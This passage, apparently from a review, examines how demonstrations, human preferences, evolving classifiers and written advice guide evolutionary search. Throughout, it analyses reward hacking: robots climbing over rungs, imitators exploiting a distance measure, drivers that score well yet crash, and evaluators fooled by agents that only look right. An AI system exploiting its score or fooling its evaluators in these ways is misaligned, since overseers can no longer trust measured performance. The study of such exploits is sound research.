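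Guided evolution didn't eliminate the mismatch, and some of the remaining errors were harmless. A legion crossing the hexagonal grid diagonally can zigzag left-right or right-left, and if it picks the opposite order from the player, every step counts as an error. About 1 percent of Bryant's own L0 moves broke the doctrine by mistake. He also saw the whole map, while the legions had only their sensors. He tried not to use information they couldn't sense, but two situations that looked different to him may have looked identical to the network.

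The rule tests are more informative. Bryant and Miikkulainen measured three things during test games: how far garrisons were from their cities, how often they went beyond the distance their doctrine allowed, and how often they broke the safety rule. Guided evolution followed the rules better than unguided evolution on all three measures under both doctrines. It reduced safety violations to zero under L0 and to a very low rate under L1, although the score never penalized them directly.

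Guided evolution also produced conforming behavior earlier in the game than plain imitation in five of the six cases. Legions start at random positions, and those trained by guided evolution took fewer turns to reach their cities and settle into the doctrine. The exception was the distance limit under L0, where imitation was slightly quicker.

The result of five out of six is weaker than it sounds because the three L0 tests largely measure whether a garrison stays in its city. One that never leaves is automatically at distance zero, within its limit and in compliance with the safety rule. Plain imitation ended up following the rules about as well and matched the player's individual moves slightly more often. Most of the likeness to the player seems to have come from copying him, just as imitation provided most of the protection in Carey's experiments with quantilizers. Evolution contributed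 a quicker start and, especially under L1, a lower pillage rate.

The study therefore measured rule-following. It is good evidence that demonstrations can convey a rule that is not in the fitness function, at least when one person plays consistently and the rule concerns situations that come up often. It did not test for reward hacking, since nobody looked for loopholes in the pillage score or counted the runs that used one.

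### When the score and the demonstrations pull apart

Bryant and Miikkulainen note that selection for game score may pull the population away from the behaviour in the recordings. The L0 strategy of keeping every garrison indoors is poor because barbarians then build up in the countryside, and unguided evolution had already found a better one. Selection therefore worked against training on the recordings, which pushed the networks towards L0.

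Whether training or selection had more influence depended on how many recorded moves the program used at a time. Bryant tried ten sample sizes, from 5 moves to 5,000, with eleven runs planned for each. With samples of 200 or fewer, the legions behaved much like those from unguided evolution, and their mismatch with the player stayed at 65 to 80 percent. With 500 or more, the mismatch dropped abruptly to 14 to 19 percent, and the pillage rate worsened. The sample size seems to have acted like the weight λ in a penalty, with a threshold between 200 and 500 moves. Under L1, a better strategy than the unguided one, training and selection pushed in roughly the same direction, and the mismatch fell more gradually.

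The L0 experiment is the part of this study most relevant to reward hacking, though Bryant didn't design it for that. To prevent hacking, demonstrations have to keep a search away from behaviour that scores better than the behaviour they show. In Legion II they did this in runs of 5,000 generations, though they raised pillage by about two percentage points. The advice in NERO had no such lasting effect, probably because it was added only once, whereas Bryant's program applied the recordings in every generation.

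There are two reasons not to expect the same protection against a real exploit. First, backpropagation corrects the network only in situations that occur in the recordings. If an exploit depends on a situation the player never encountered, such as a bug that appears when four legions stand in a row, training would do little to correct it directly, although it could still disrupt the exploit by changing weights that the network uses everywhere. Second, the score advantage at stake in Legion II was small. The method breeds neurons by rank, so a huge advantage doesn't directly give a neuron more offspring than a small one. But the noise of three randomly generated games can easily hide a small advantage, while a huge one would put the neuron at the top nearly every time.

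In some runs, the mismatch also didn't fall steadily. Bryant shows one in which it rose again and stayed high for long periods, even though he plotted it only at generations that had set a new best game score. He doesn't explain the rise, but it is what one would expect if selection for game score sometimes outweighed the influence of the demonstrations. Game scores could also interfere at the end of a run, because the program returned the network that did best in a separate set of validation games, even if another network played more like Bryant.

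As a remedy, Bryant and Miikkulainen suggest rewarding networks for scoring close to the player instead of for scoring as well as possible. If s(x) is a network's pillage rate and h is the player's, the search would maximize

−|s(x) − h|.

With h at 6 percent, a network at 4 percent would do no better than one at 8 percent, and selection would no longer favour abandoning the doctrine to lower the pillage rate. They didn't test the idea. It would probably discourage exploits that produce spectacular scores, since those scores would now count as failures. But it also removes any reward for outdoing the player, and a team could match the player's 6 percent in the wrong way, by guarding its cities badly and hunting very well.

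The mismatch measure has a weakness too. It checks a network's choices only in positions that the player reached, but in a real game each move changes the position, so a few unusual moves can lead to positions he never reached. Bryant notes that in preliminary experiments, game scores and mismatch did not improve together. Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin policies drifted in much the same way. The rule tests avoid this problem because Bryant and Miikkulainen took them from games that the networks played themselves. But they could write those tests only because they already knew the rules.

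### Demonstrating a way out of a local optimum

In Legion II, the recordings competed with the score. By contrast, *Avoiding local optima with user demonstrations and low-level control* (Celis, Hornby and Bongard, 2013) used a demonstration to help the search reach a high score it would otherwise have missed.

The robot has to walk and avoid an obstacle, in a task with an obvious local optimum. For example, if the fitness function rewarded closeness to a target behind a wall, a robot that walked straight up to the wall would score higher than one that set off sideways to get round it, until the second robot was most of the way there. Selection would keep the first robot and discard the second, even though a person would see the way round at once.

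In most interactive evolution, the user can only choose among the candidates shown, so if none of them gets around an obstacle, the user has no useful choice. Celis and colleagues let the user control the robot directly, at a low level, to show it what to do. A demonstration can therefore supply a solution that the search would never have presented. Giving a demonstration is more tiring than stating a preference, so the system stores it and reuses it as the search continues.

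They compared this with two fully automatic searches. One used a high-level fitness function that was vulnerable to the trap, and the other used a mid-level function they designed to remove it. The demonstrations did better than most variants of these searches, and Celis and colleagues conclude that even inexpert users can contribute useful intuitions.

"Most" means that some variant of an automatic search may have done at least as well. This matters because a designer who can see the trap can often rewrite the fitness function to avoid it. Demonstrations have the advantage where a detour is easier to show than to describe in a formula. The experiment measured only deception and did not test for reward hacking.

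### Models of what the user prefers

Another way to reduce user fatigue is to train a model to predict the person's judgements and use its predictions in place of most of them. These systems learn from preferences, not demonstrations, but they too add human input to an existing fitness function. In *Rapid Human-Computer Interactive Conceptual Design of Mobile and Manipulative Robot Systems*, Hornby and Bongard (2015) describe several years of work on this approach, which they call fitness-based search with preference-based policy learning. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) set out a loop in which a robot shows an expert a candidate behaviour, the expert ranks it against others, and the robot uses an estimate learned from the rankings to build new candidates.

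In Hornby and Bongard's test problem, a four-legged robot has to get round a wall to a target on the far side. Its fitness rises as the readings of its five light sensors, over 1,000 time steps, come closer to the readings at the target. They roughly estimate that a robot that stays on the near side of the wall can score at most 0.88. In their 2013 experiment, the search reached a result faster with both the fitness function and a model of the user than with either alone.

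A 2014 version multiplies each candidate's original fitness score by σ, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how well the candidate would fare against the rest of the population in the user's judgment. The user watches two robots and picks one, and a small neural network learns to predict such choices. The program calculates σ from these predictions. Suppose a robot pressed against the wall has an original score of 0.87 and a σ of 0.3, while a robot heading for the wall's right-hand edge has a score of 0.80 and a σ of 0.7. The products are 0.26 and 0.56, so selection now favours the robot taking the detour.

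The program saves effort by assuming that preferences are consistent. If the user prefers A to B and B to C, it infers that the user prefers A to C. Placing a new robot among 16 that the user has already ranked takes at most six choices.

To test whether two users are better than one, Hornby and Bongard replaced the people with simulated users. Each was a short program that always preferred the robot furthest right (or left) halfway through the attempt, and gave one answer per minute for half an hour. A run succeeded if at least one robot in the final generations got past the wall.

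| Simulated users | Successful runs out of 300 | Average generations per run |
|---|---|---|
| One, preferring the right | 53 (17.7%) | 312 |
| Two, both preferring the right | 86 (28.7%) | 259 |
| Two, preferring opposite sides | 25 (8.3%) | 248 |

Two users who agreed produced more successes than one, even though training the extra models took computing time and reduced the number of generations. Two who disagreed produced less than half as many successes as a single user. The program was supposed to detect disagreement and model the users separately, but it still used a joint model in 53 percent of the generations. The two users never judged the same robot, so their answers never directly conflicted and the joint model could memorize both sets.

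The experiment also concerns deception. It gives little evidence of how much real people would help, because the simulated users already knew the way round the wall and never made a mistake. All three conditions included a user, so the table doesn't show what guidance adds to the fitness function alone.

The preference model's only input for each robot is six sensor readings taken at the halfway point, five of light and one of compass direction. Two robots with the same readings at that moment therefore get the same σ, whatever they do afterwards. The model can steer a search round a wall, but it would be no safeguard against exploits that begin in the second half.

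The same researchers, Hornby and Bongard, had earlier let a preference model direct the search by itself. In *Learning Comparative User Models for Accelerating Human-Computer Collaborative Search* (2012), they found their system 2.5 times faster and 15 times more reliable than basic interactive evolution, again with a simulated user. More recently, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, use an evolution strategy to propose robot behaviours for users to rank. They argue that existing methods focus on learning preferences efficiently or accurately and don't account for what users expect while ranking, which can put people off using the robots at all.

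Another example from Hornby and Bongard's project is much closer to reward hacking than the wall is. They evolved a robot to travel by swinging underneath a row of suspended rungs, but in some solutions the robot swung itself up between two rungs and walked along the top. They call this a local optimum. If the score measures distance, it also fits the definition of reward hacking, because the robot travels well without doing what its designers wanted.

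Hornby and Bongard describe two remedies. The user can lay planks just above the rungs, so that the robot hits them when it tries to climb through. This changes the environment and needs no model of the user. Alternatively, the user can watch pairs of robots and repeatedly choose the one that swings properly but soon falls off, even though the other walks slightly further along the top. The model learns this preference, and the search goes back to improving robots that stay below the rungs. Here the user's judgement overrules the score, whereas in the wall example it only helps the search raise a score that already measured the right thing. Hornby and Bongard offer the example as an illustration and do not report how often robots climbed on top with or without the user's help.

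## Experiments in which human examples or judgements replace the fitness function

A user who keeps voting against robots that walk along the top of the rungs is working against the fitness function. The designer could instead drop the function, but selection would then need another evaluator. Researchers have tried classifiers that evolve alongside the candidates, a person who picks the parents, and scores computed from many people's comparisons. A search may be able to exploit any of these too.

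### Classifiers that evolve with the imitators

A search that rewards only resemblance to the demonstrations needs a definition of resemblance, and a bad definition is as easy to exploit as a bad game score. *Turing learning* (Li, Gauci and Groß, 2016) avoids defining resemblance by evolving a population of imitators against a population of classifiers, which label recordings of movement as genuine or counterfeit.

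An imitator's fitness is the share of classifiers that label its recording genuine, so an imitator that passes 30 of 100 classifiers scores 0.3. A classifier's fitness is

½ · (share of genuine recordings it labels genuine + share of counterfeits it labels counterfeit).

A classifier that labelled everything genuine would score 0.5, no better than guessing. As the classifiers improve, they stop labelling crude imitations as genuine. Generative adversarial networks, which another group invented independently in 2014 to produce realistic images, use the same idea but learn by gradients.

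The demonstrators in these experiments were robots that Li and colleagues had programmed, so the researchers could compare what the imitators learned with the true rule. Each robot has two wheels, with speeds from −1 (full reverse) to 1 (full forward), and a sensor that detects only whether another robot is straight ahead. If the sensor detects no robot, the robot sets its left wheel to −0.7 and its right wheel to −1.0, and reverses in a circle. If the sensor detects one, the robot sets the wheels to 1.0 and −1.0 and spins on the spot. A group that follows this rule gathers into a tight cluster.

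An imitator is a list of four wheel speeds, which a replica robot tests among ten genuine robots. The classifiers are small neural networks that receive a robot's forward and turning speeds ten times a second for ten seconds, but not its sensor readings.

Li and colleagues ran this 30 times in simulation, for 1,000 generations with 100 imitators and 100 classifiers. On average, the highest-rated imitators were off by 0.01 to 0.07 on each of the four speeds. Swarms of 50 replicas clustered as tightly as the originals. In another task, in which robots push objects into a heap, 26 of the 30 imitators produced heaps that did not differ significantly from the originals'. Ten five-hour runs of the clustering task with real robots under an overhead camera recovered the speeds with average errors of 0.08 or less.

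Li and colleagues then replaced the classifiers with a fixed distance measure, which summed the squared differences between the imitator's speed and each demonstrator's at every moment. The search failed because the imitator and the demonstrators face different ways, so they detect other robots at different times. Even a perfect copy will often be spinning while a demonstrator is reversing, or vice versa, and each mismatch increases the measured distance.

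The demonstrators' left wheel turns at −0.7 when they detect nothing, which is 91.2 percent of the time, and at 1.0 when they detect another robot, which is the other 8.8 percent. Its average speed is therefore −0.55. A perfect copy of the demonstrators has an expected squared error of 0.46, while a robot whose left wheel always turns at −0.55 has an expected squared error of 0.23. The measure therefore gives a better score to a robot that ignores its sensor than to an exact copy. Li and colleagues prove that, for such tasks, the optimum of this kind of measure always differs from the demonstrators' behaviour. In their runs, the search settled on about −0.54 whether or not the sensor detected a robot.

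This fits the definition of reward hacking, because the winning imitators scored better than the demonstrators would have but had lost the response to other robots that makes the swarm gather. However, the proof covers only squared differences at matching moments. A fixed measure that compared how often each speed occurs would not reward averaging in this way, so the result doesn't rule out fixed distance measures in general.

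Imitators might exploit weaknesses in the classifiers instead of matching the true rule. Li and colleagues knew the true rule, so they could look for this, at least indirectly. They generated 1,000 random rules and ran the method once on each. In over 89 percent of cases, the top imitator's average error was below 0.05. In 43 cases it was above 0.1, even though these imitators had the highest fitness in their populations. Some of them may have exploited the classifiers, while others may come from runs in which neither population improved much.

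The classifiers were also narrower than their fitness suggested. Li and colleagues tested them on 14,641 combinations of wheel speeds, spread evenly over the whole range. After the first few generations, the classifier with the highest fitness was right only 62 to 80 percent of the time. The population also contained much better classifiers, the best of which eventually exceeded 95 percent, but identifying them required a test with known answers. Li and colleagues explain that the imitators soon become very similar to one another, so selection favours classifiers that specialize in this small group, even if they can no longer recognize other counterfeits.

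Freezing the top classifier and using it as the fitness function for a new search would therefore be risky. Li and colleagues note that other researchers have easily fooled fixed image classifiers, whereas their own classifiers can adapt to a new trick. They don't rule out that some imitators could defeat even these adaptive classifiers. The search also can't learn anything that doesn't affect the classifiers' input. For example, a replica that overheated its motors would pass as long as its speeds looked right.

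Le Clei and Bellec (2023), in *Generative Adversarial Neuroevolution for Control Behaviour Imitation*, applied much the same scheme to eight standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. Their demonstrators were not people either, but agents that reinforcement learning had already trained. Each population had 64 neural networks. In every generation, each classifier met one imitator and rated both the imitator's run and a demonstrator's run from 0 (fake) to 1 (genuine). With D for this rating, the fitness values were

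imitator: D(imitation)

classifier: D(demonstration) − D(imitation).

Copies of the better half of each population then replaced the worse half.

The imitators had no access to the task's own score, yet on all eight tasks the best of them eventually scored as high as the demonstrators. This took fewer than 100 generations on some tasks and a few thousand on others. The task score served as an independent check and was consistent with the classifiers' judgements, but it is a rough check because very different behaviours can earn the same score. Le Clei and Bellec also compared how the score built up during a run, and the imitators' curves came to resemble the demonstrators'. But in three of the tasks every step earns the same reward until the run ends, so the curve shows little more than the run's length.

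An earlier study, *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks To Imitate Human Behaviour In Shinobi III* (Le Cleï, 2021), did use human demonstrations, recorded from two people playing a ninja video game. Neither player was trying to collect points, so an agent evolved to maximize the score behaved quite differently from them. One player ran to the right without jumping or throwing anything, defeated the first enemy with a single swing of a blade, and ignored the second, who was in a tree.

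With enough computing power, some imitators of this player became almost indistinguishable from the original, according to the researchers' own ratings. The researchers rated only the first few seconds of play, and only the closest of three imitators from each population. The study suggests that human demonstrations can produce behaviour that a score would not have selected. The researchers did not look for loopholes, so the study provides no evidence about them.

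### A person who picks the parents

Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, object to explicit objectives because of deception, meaning that the intermediate steps towards a goal often look nothing like it, as when an alien face on Picbreeder led to a car. As part of their evidence, they took a picture of a skull that Picbreeder users had bred in 74 generations and used the same evolutionary algorithm to search for it automatically. The search failed in all 20 attempts, each of 30,000 generations.

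The automated search reproduced some simpler pictures. According to Woolley (2012), in *Novelty-assisted Interactive Evolution Of Control Behaviors*, the networks that drew them were up to three times as complex as the original networks. They were also brittle, and scored well by exploiting accidental features of the target. The search succeeded if the aim was only to get the picture. But Picbreeder's users also breed new pictures from what they find, and one butterfly gave rise to a family of winged creatures. If the network was also meant to support further breeding, the result comes close to reward hacking.

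The comparison between users and algorithm is less even than it looks, because the people who bred the skull weren't looking for a skull and would have been just as satisfied with many other pictures, while the automated search had to reproduce one particular image. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that how to interpret these results is controversial, and that objectives are sometimes useful, especially for perfecting a behaviour that is already nearly right.

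One way to search without an objective is novelty search, which rewards a candidate for behaving differently from its predecessors. Its score is

ρ(x) = the average distance from x to the k most similar behaviours found so far,

with k = 15 in this experiment. For a robot in a maze, Woolley and Stanley define behaviour as the place where the robot ends up, so the search rewards robots for reaching new places. In very large spaces it can get lost, because most new behaviours lead nowhere.

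People may see which behaviours are promising, but they get tired. Woolley and Stanley, citing a 2001 review by Takagi, write that a typical session of interactive evolution lasts only 10 to 20 generations. They add that most of the significant discoveries take more generations than one user can complete in a session. Picbreeder gets round this by letting each user continue from pictures that others have published.

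Woolley and Stanley instead use novelty search for most of the exploration. The user sees the paths of 12 robots drawn through the maze, selects the promising ones and presses one of three buttons. "Step" breeds the next 12 robots directly. "Novelty" starts a novelty search from the selected robots and returns a new set of behaviours. "Optimize" starts an ordinary search for robots that get closer to the goal.

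Six people tested the system, each solving two mazes five times. None was an author, but all were familiar with evolutionary algorithms and novelty search. The robots could sense nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal, and had 400 time steps to reach it. Both mazes had dead ends where a search that rewarded finishing close to the goal would get stuck.

The users had an obvious advantage, since they could see the whole maze. To allow for this, Woolley and Stanley included a search whose fitness function contained the correct route as a series of waypoints:

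f = n + (1 − d),

where n is the number of waypoints the robot has reached and d is the remaining distance to the next one, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Each type of search had 30 runs per maze.

| Type of search | Average evaluations, medium maze | Average evaluations, hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| User with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
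| Fitness function with waypoints | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Fitness function based on distance to the goal | 55,066 | only 4 of 30 runs succeeded |

The users needed less than a third as many evaluations as the search with waypoints and were at least twice as fast. Including the time they spent choosing, they took about five minutes on the medium maze and under seven on the hard one. They made about 30 choices per run. Looking at every candidate, 12 at a time, would have taken around 600 screens.

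The waypoints already mark the route, so knowing the route can't be the whole explanation. Woolley and Stanley argue that the path through the maze differs from the path through the search. A robot that gets far along the corridor by looping back on itself may be a worse parent than one that moves smoothly but doesn't get as far. People notice this at once, though few would think to include it in a score. Woolley's dissertation reports that the method also sped up the evolution of a controller for a simulated octopus arm, a much harder task.

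The sample was small. The same six experts did all 30 runs on each maze and may have improved with practice, but the statistical tests treated the runs as independent. On the medium maze, the standard deviation of the number of choices (40.5) was larger than the average (30.1), so some runs must have taken far more choices than the average. Mazes are also unusually easy to judge, because a user can read a trail in a moment. If users had to watch 12 robots walk for half a minute each before every choice, 30 choices would take three hours.

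The users sometimes used a fitness function too, through the "Optimize" option, which made up 22 percent of their choices on the medium maze and 12 percent on the hard one. While it ran, the search could have exploited any loophole in the distance score, though the user would have seen the result before breeding from it.

How easily a search could exploit the user depends on what the trails show. If a bug in the simulator let a robot pass through a wall, the trail would show it, and the user could reject a robot that a distance score would have rewarded. But a robot whose turns happen to fit this one maze leaves the same trail as one that can navigate mazes in general, so a user who wanted the general navigator could not tell them apart. Woolley and Stanley measured how quickly users escaped from dead ends and did not test for either kind of exploit.

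### Scores based on people's comparisons

Sharing the work among many people reduces the burden on each of them. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, do this to evolve reward functions for reinforcement learning. Each candidate is a short Python program that tells an agent how well it is doing. A generation goes like this:

1. The language model GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and a separate agent trains on each.
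2. People watch pairs of video clips, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the agent that behaves better. They also tick boxes to indicate what they liked and what needs work.
3. The program turns these choices into scores with the Elo system, which chess uses to rate players. An agent's Elo score becomes the fitness of the reward function that trained it.
4. GPT-4 receives some of the better reward functions together with the evaluators' comments. It changes one component of a function, or combines the best components of two.

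Hazra and colleagues relied on people instead of a fitness function because a designer who could write a good fitness function for driving could probably have written a good reward function to begin with.

Hazra and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: driving a car, running with a humanoid body, and opening a door with a robot hand. Each search lasted seven generations. In each generation, ten evaluators judged 20 pairs of clips each, for a total of 1,400 judgements per search. The method also needed a lot of computing. Training one generation of drivers took about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors. The reported results come from only two random seeds.

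For comparison, they ran the same search with a written fitness function and automatic feedback in place of the evaluators. They also ran Eureka, an earlier method that keeps only the best reward function from each round, once with evaluators and once with the fitness function and automatic feedback. A new group of evaluators then compared the best agents from all the methods. Every agent started with an Elo score of 1500.

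| Method | Driving | Running | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert at the wheel | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve with human judgements | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve with a written fitness function | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with human judgements | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka with a written fitness function | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Reward function written by experts | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

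Human judgements improved both methods on every task. On the standard Elo scale used in chess, REvolve's lead over its automatic version implies that evaluators would prefer REvolve's agent in 57 to 60 percent of comparisons. This lead can't be attributed to the evaluators' choices alone, because the version with human evaluators also gave GPT-4 more detailed comments.

The improvement looks more like better search than less reward hacking, because the version with human judgements did better than the automatic version both on the written fitness functions and with the evaluators. If the automatic version had been hacking the written function, it should have scored well on that function and badly with the evaluators.

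But the written fitness function for driving did not measure driving very well. Hazra and colleagues used the best reward functions for driving to train new agents in a different simulated environment with heavier traffic. The human driver completed all 1,000 steps there, while the REvolve agent's runs ended after an average of 135. Yet their fitness scores were close, at 0.75 for the human and 0.68 for the agent. The researchers suspect that the agent's vision system sometimes missed oncoming cars. A search that optimized this fitness function for long enough might well find drivers that score highly even though they crash early.

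The evaluators in REvolve are harder to exploit than a fitness function, mainly because they see so few candidates. Seven generations of 16 make 112 agents, whereas Woolley and Stanley's users went through about 7,000 candidates in a few minutes. With so little selection, an agent that merely looks good on video is unlikely to appear. The agents also learn from the written reward functions, never from the evaluators' choices. An agent that exploits a flaw in its reward function will probably look odd on video, and the evaluators will then vote the function down.

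This protection has limits. The evaluators see only 30 to 40 seconds of behaviour, so they can't reject an exploit that appears later. They also judge each reward function by one agent in one environment. If somebody uses the winning function elsewhere, as in the test with heavier traffic, a new agent may find a flaw that the first one missed, and nobody may be watching. The functions are at least readable code that a person can inspect before using. Hazra and colleagues did not count how many agents exploited their rewards, so we can't tell from the experiment whether human judgements made such exploits rarer.

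### Judgements of similarity

People can also judge how similar two candidates are, without deciding which is better. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses such judgements in quality-diversity search, which looks for many good solutions at once and keeps them in an archive that works like a grid. For pictures of bears, one axis might be the size of the bear and the other the kind of landscape. The search keeps the best picture for each cell, so a good picture of a small bear by a lake doesn't have to compete with a good picture of a large bear on a rock.

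Normally the designer has to define the axes. Ding and colleagues learn them from judgements about sets of three: is the second or the third solution more like the first? A small model places every solution in a space with a few dimensions, which become the axes of the grid. If a person finds 1 and 2 more alike than 1 and 3, training reduces the loss

max(0, m + D(1,2) − D(1,3)),

where D is the distance between two solutions in this space. The loss reaches zero when the similar pair is closer together than the other pair by at least the margin m.

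The human judgements thus define which solutions count as different, but a separate objective still decides which one each cell keeps. The method therefore replaces only part of what the designer would otherwise write. If the objective has a loophole, the archive may collect a different way of exploiting it in every cell.

Ding and colleagues first tried the method on a robot arm and a maze. They simulated the human judgements by calculating which positions were closest together, and scored the results from 0 to 100 by adding up the quality of the solutions across the cells of a reference grid.

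| Source of the axes | Robot arm | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's own axes | 74.8 | 42.7 |
| Similarity judgements, collected throughout the search | 72.5 | 42.0 |
| Similarity judgements, collected only at the start | 54.5 | 35.6 |
| Best automatic method without judgements | 53.0 | 40.0 |

These figures count every solution the search found. If we count only the solutions still in the archive at the end, the method with continuing judgements drops to 56.4 for the arm and 22.5 for the maze, while the scores with the designer's axes stay the same. So the search found nearly as much variety as it would have with the designer's axes, but the learned grid discarded a good deal of it.

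The difference between collecting judgements throughout the search and collecting them only at the start is relevant to other learned evaluators. The first solutions are random and mostly poor, and a model that has learned only from those is unlikely to evaluate correctly the better ones that the search soon reaches. Turing Learning keeps its classifiers up to date by evolving them, and Ding and colleagues do so by asking for more judgements.

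A third experiment used an image generator to search for varied pictures that match a caption. DreamSim, a model trained on human judgements, supplied the answers to the similarity questions, and another model, CLIP, scored how well each picture matched its caption. In a blind study with 50 participants, 58 percent preferred the resulting sets of pictures and 32 percent preferred random sets from the same generator that had been filtered with CLIP. For captions with two objects, such as "a brown car and a red clock", 53 percent found the new method's pictures more accurate and 41 percent found the others more accurate.

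The participants' judgements are useful evidence because the search did not optimize for them. If the pictures had merely exploited weaknesses in CLIP, people would presumably not have found them more accurate. DreamSim, the similarity model, could have weaknesses of its own, though. A picture might get its own cell because DreamSim rates an odd blotch as a major difference, even if no person would find the picture interestingly different.

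*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a similar method developed at about the same time. The method uses judgements of which two of three solutions are most alike and which two differ most, and the paper reports better results than Ding and colleagues' method on standard tasks. The comparison also concerns how well people's judgements can define variety, and has little bearing on whether the quality score is sound.

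Some systems replace the quality score as well. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), a language model's ratings of evolved texts serve as the fitness score. To check these ratings, human annotators rated texts from different parts of the archive, and their average ratings tended to rise with the model's. But the two could still diverge on the texts the model rates highest, which is where a longer search would end up.

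Testing a learned evaluator on human judgements that it wasn't trained on has the same weakness. Ding and colleagues found that the better their similarity model predicted such judgements, the better the search went, and they recommend using this accuracy to decide whether the model has enough data. The test is sensible for ordinary solutions, but exploits are unusual by nature, and the test set may contain nothing like them. A designer can often repair a programmed evaluator by changing a line of code, whereas repairing a learned one usually takes new judgements about the candidates that exploited it.

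The form of the judgement may also matter. In the Rainbow Teaming project that Dharna and colleagues describe, a judge that compared answers was harder for the evolutionary search to fool than a model that scored them. But the simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp objects still fooled people who were comparing pairs of clips.

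## Experiments with rules written by people as advice

A person who votes against bad candidates has to wait for them to appear, but someone who already knows part of the answer could state it as a rule. *Incorporating Advice into Neuroevolution of Adaptive Agents* (Yong, Stanley and colleagues, 2006) tried this with the simulated robots of the video game NERO. Robots that had learned to run to a flag would run straight into a wall in the way, and evolution needed about a minute of game time to find a way round that any player could see at once. The goal was faster learning and more believable characters. The experiments did not test for reward hacking, but they do show what selection can do to a rule written by a person.

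### Turning a rule into a piece of network

The player writes the advice in a small formal language, not in the plain language that people now use to advise language models. It has if-then rules, loops, and commands that raise or lower an output. Karpov, Valsalam and Miikkulainen (2011), in *Human-Assisted Neuroevolution Through Shaping, Advice and Examples*, give a rule for getting round a wall, which in words is:

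- If wall sensor A reads more than 0.5, set speed to 1 and turn to 1.
- Otherwise, if wall sensor B reads more than 0.5, set speed to 1 and turn to −1.

A wall sensor reads 1 if there is a wall in its direction and 0 if there isn't. A speed of 1 is full speed, and the turn runs from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right).

The translation into a network follows KBANN, short for knowledge-based artificial neural networks. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, developed it to combine what people know about a subject with training on classified examples. Each condition becomes a logistic unit, whose output is

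1 / (1 + e^−(w·s + b)),

where s is the sensor reading, w the weight of the connection and b the bias. Take w = 10 and b = −5. If sensor A reads 1, the sum in the brackets is 5 and the unit's output is 0.99. If the sensor reads 0, the sum is −5 and the output is 0.01. A reading of exactly 0.5 would give 0.5, so the unit is a slightly blurred version of "more than 0.5". Smaller numbers blur it further: with a weight of 4 and a bias of −2, the two outputs would be 0.88 and 0.12.

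The unit then needs connections to the motors. Suppose each motor adds up the signals it receives, and the unit connects to both speed and turn with a weight of 1. When there is a wall, both motors receive 0.99, and the robot moves right at nearly full speed. When there is no wall, they receive 0.01, so the rest of the network controls the robot.

A second unit encodes the "otherwise" part of the rule. It has a weight of 10 from sensor B, −10 from sensor A and the same bias of −5. Its output is 0.99 only if B detects a wall and A does not. If both detect one, the weights cancel and the output drops to 0.01. The unit connects to the turn motor with a weight of −1, so it steers the robot left.

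Even before evolution changes anything, the advice is only one influence on the robot's behaviour, because the robot's existing network keeps sending signals too. If the flag is to the left and the old connections send −0.6 to the turn motor, the total is 0.39, and the robot turns gently right instead of hard right.

### Splicing the advice into the population

NERO's robots evolve through NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), a method that changes the structure of networks as well as their weights. *Computational Intelligence in Games*, a 2006 survey by Miikkulainen, Bryant and colleagues of their own work, explains its three main ideas. NEAT starts with networks that have no hidden units, and mutations add units and connections, which survive if they raise fitness. Each new piece of structure gets a number that descendants inherit, so the program can match corresponding parts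 when it crosses two networks of different shapes. NEAT also groups similar networks into species that compete mainly among themselves, which gives a new structure time to improve before it competes with the whole population.

NERO puts 50 robots on the field at once. Every few moments the program removes one of the worst and replaces it with the offspring of two of the best. When the player gives advice, the program takes the best robot from each of the top five species, adds the advice to its network and makes four slightly mutated copies of it. These 20 copies replace the 20 worst robots. The other 30 continue without the advice, although the summary in *Interactive Neuroevolution* describes the advice as going into every network.

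The player also sets a confidence in the advice, from 0 to 1. At 0, the part of the network that encodes the advice evolves like the rest, and at 1 it never changes. At 0.5, it has a 50 percent chance of being open to mutation each time a robot reproduces. Yong and colleagues write that full confidence allows hard rules to be implemented.

### Round the wall, first right and then left

In the main experiment, the robots started in front of a wall with a flag behind it. They had learned to run to a flag but had never encountered a wall. Each lived for 5.5 seconds and needed three to five seconds to reach the flag by the shortest route, which left little time for detours. The advice was to go round the right-hand side. Yong and colleagues moved the flag twice, counted how many of the 50 robots reached it, and averaged the counts over three runs. They compared robots without advice to robots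 with advice at confidences of 0.5 and 1.

| Generations | Position of the flag | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0–600 | Behind the wall, with the route round the right | Advised robots learned faster. At generation 450, about 13 robots reached the flag with full-confidence advice and 11 without advice |
| 601–1,400 | Close behind the wall on the left, out of reach in time by the right-hand route | Robots without advice took over 200 generations longer to adapt. Confidence of 0.5 was faster than 1 |
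| 1,401–2,100 | Near the first position, slightly further right | All three versions relearned the route equally well |

In the first phase, 13 robots out of 50 instead of 11 is a real but modest improvement, and there were only three runs.

The researchers were surprised that robots given the advice still adapted faster in the second phase, when the advice was wrong. The successful networks still used the advice, but mutations had turned its right-hand detour into a left-hand one. In the worked example, changing the first unit's connection to the turn motor from 1 to −1 would be enough to do this. The rest of the rule, which detects the wall and keeps the robot moving, was as useful as before. The advice was therefore wrong in only one respect, and the experiment doesn't show how quickly a population would recover from advice that was wrong throughout.

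Robots with full-confidence advice also learned to go left, but more slowly. Evolution could not alter the rule itself, but it could alter the rest of the network. For example, a new connection with a weight of −2 from the wall sensor to the turn motor would bring the total to 0.99 − 2 = −1.01, which is hard left. Full confidence therefore fixes a few weights but leaves the behaviour free to change, so someone who wants to forbid a behaviour cannot rely on it.

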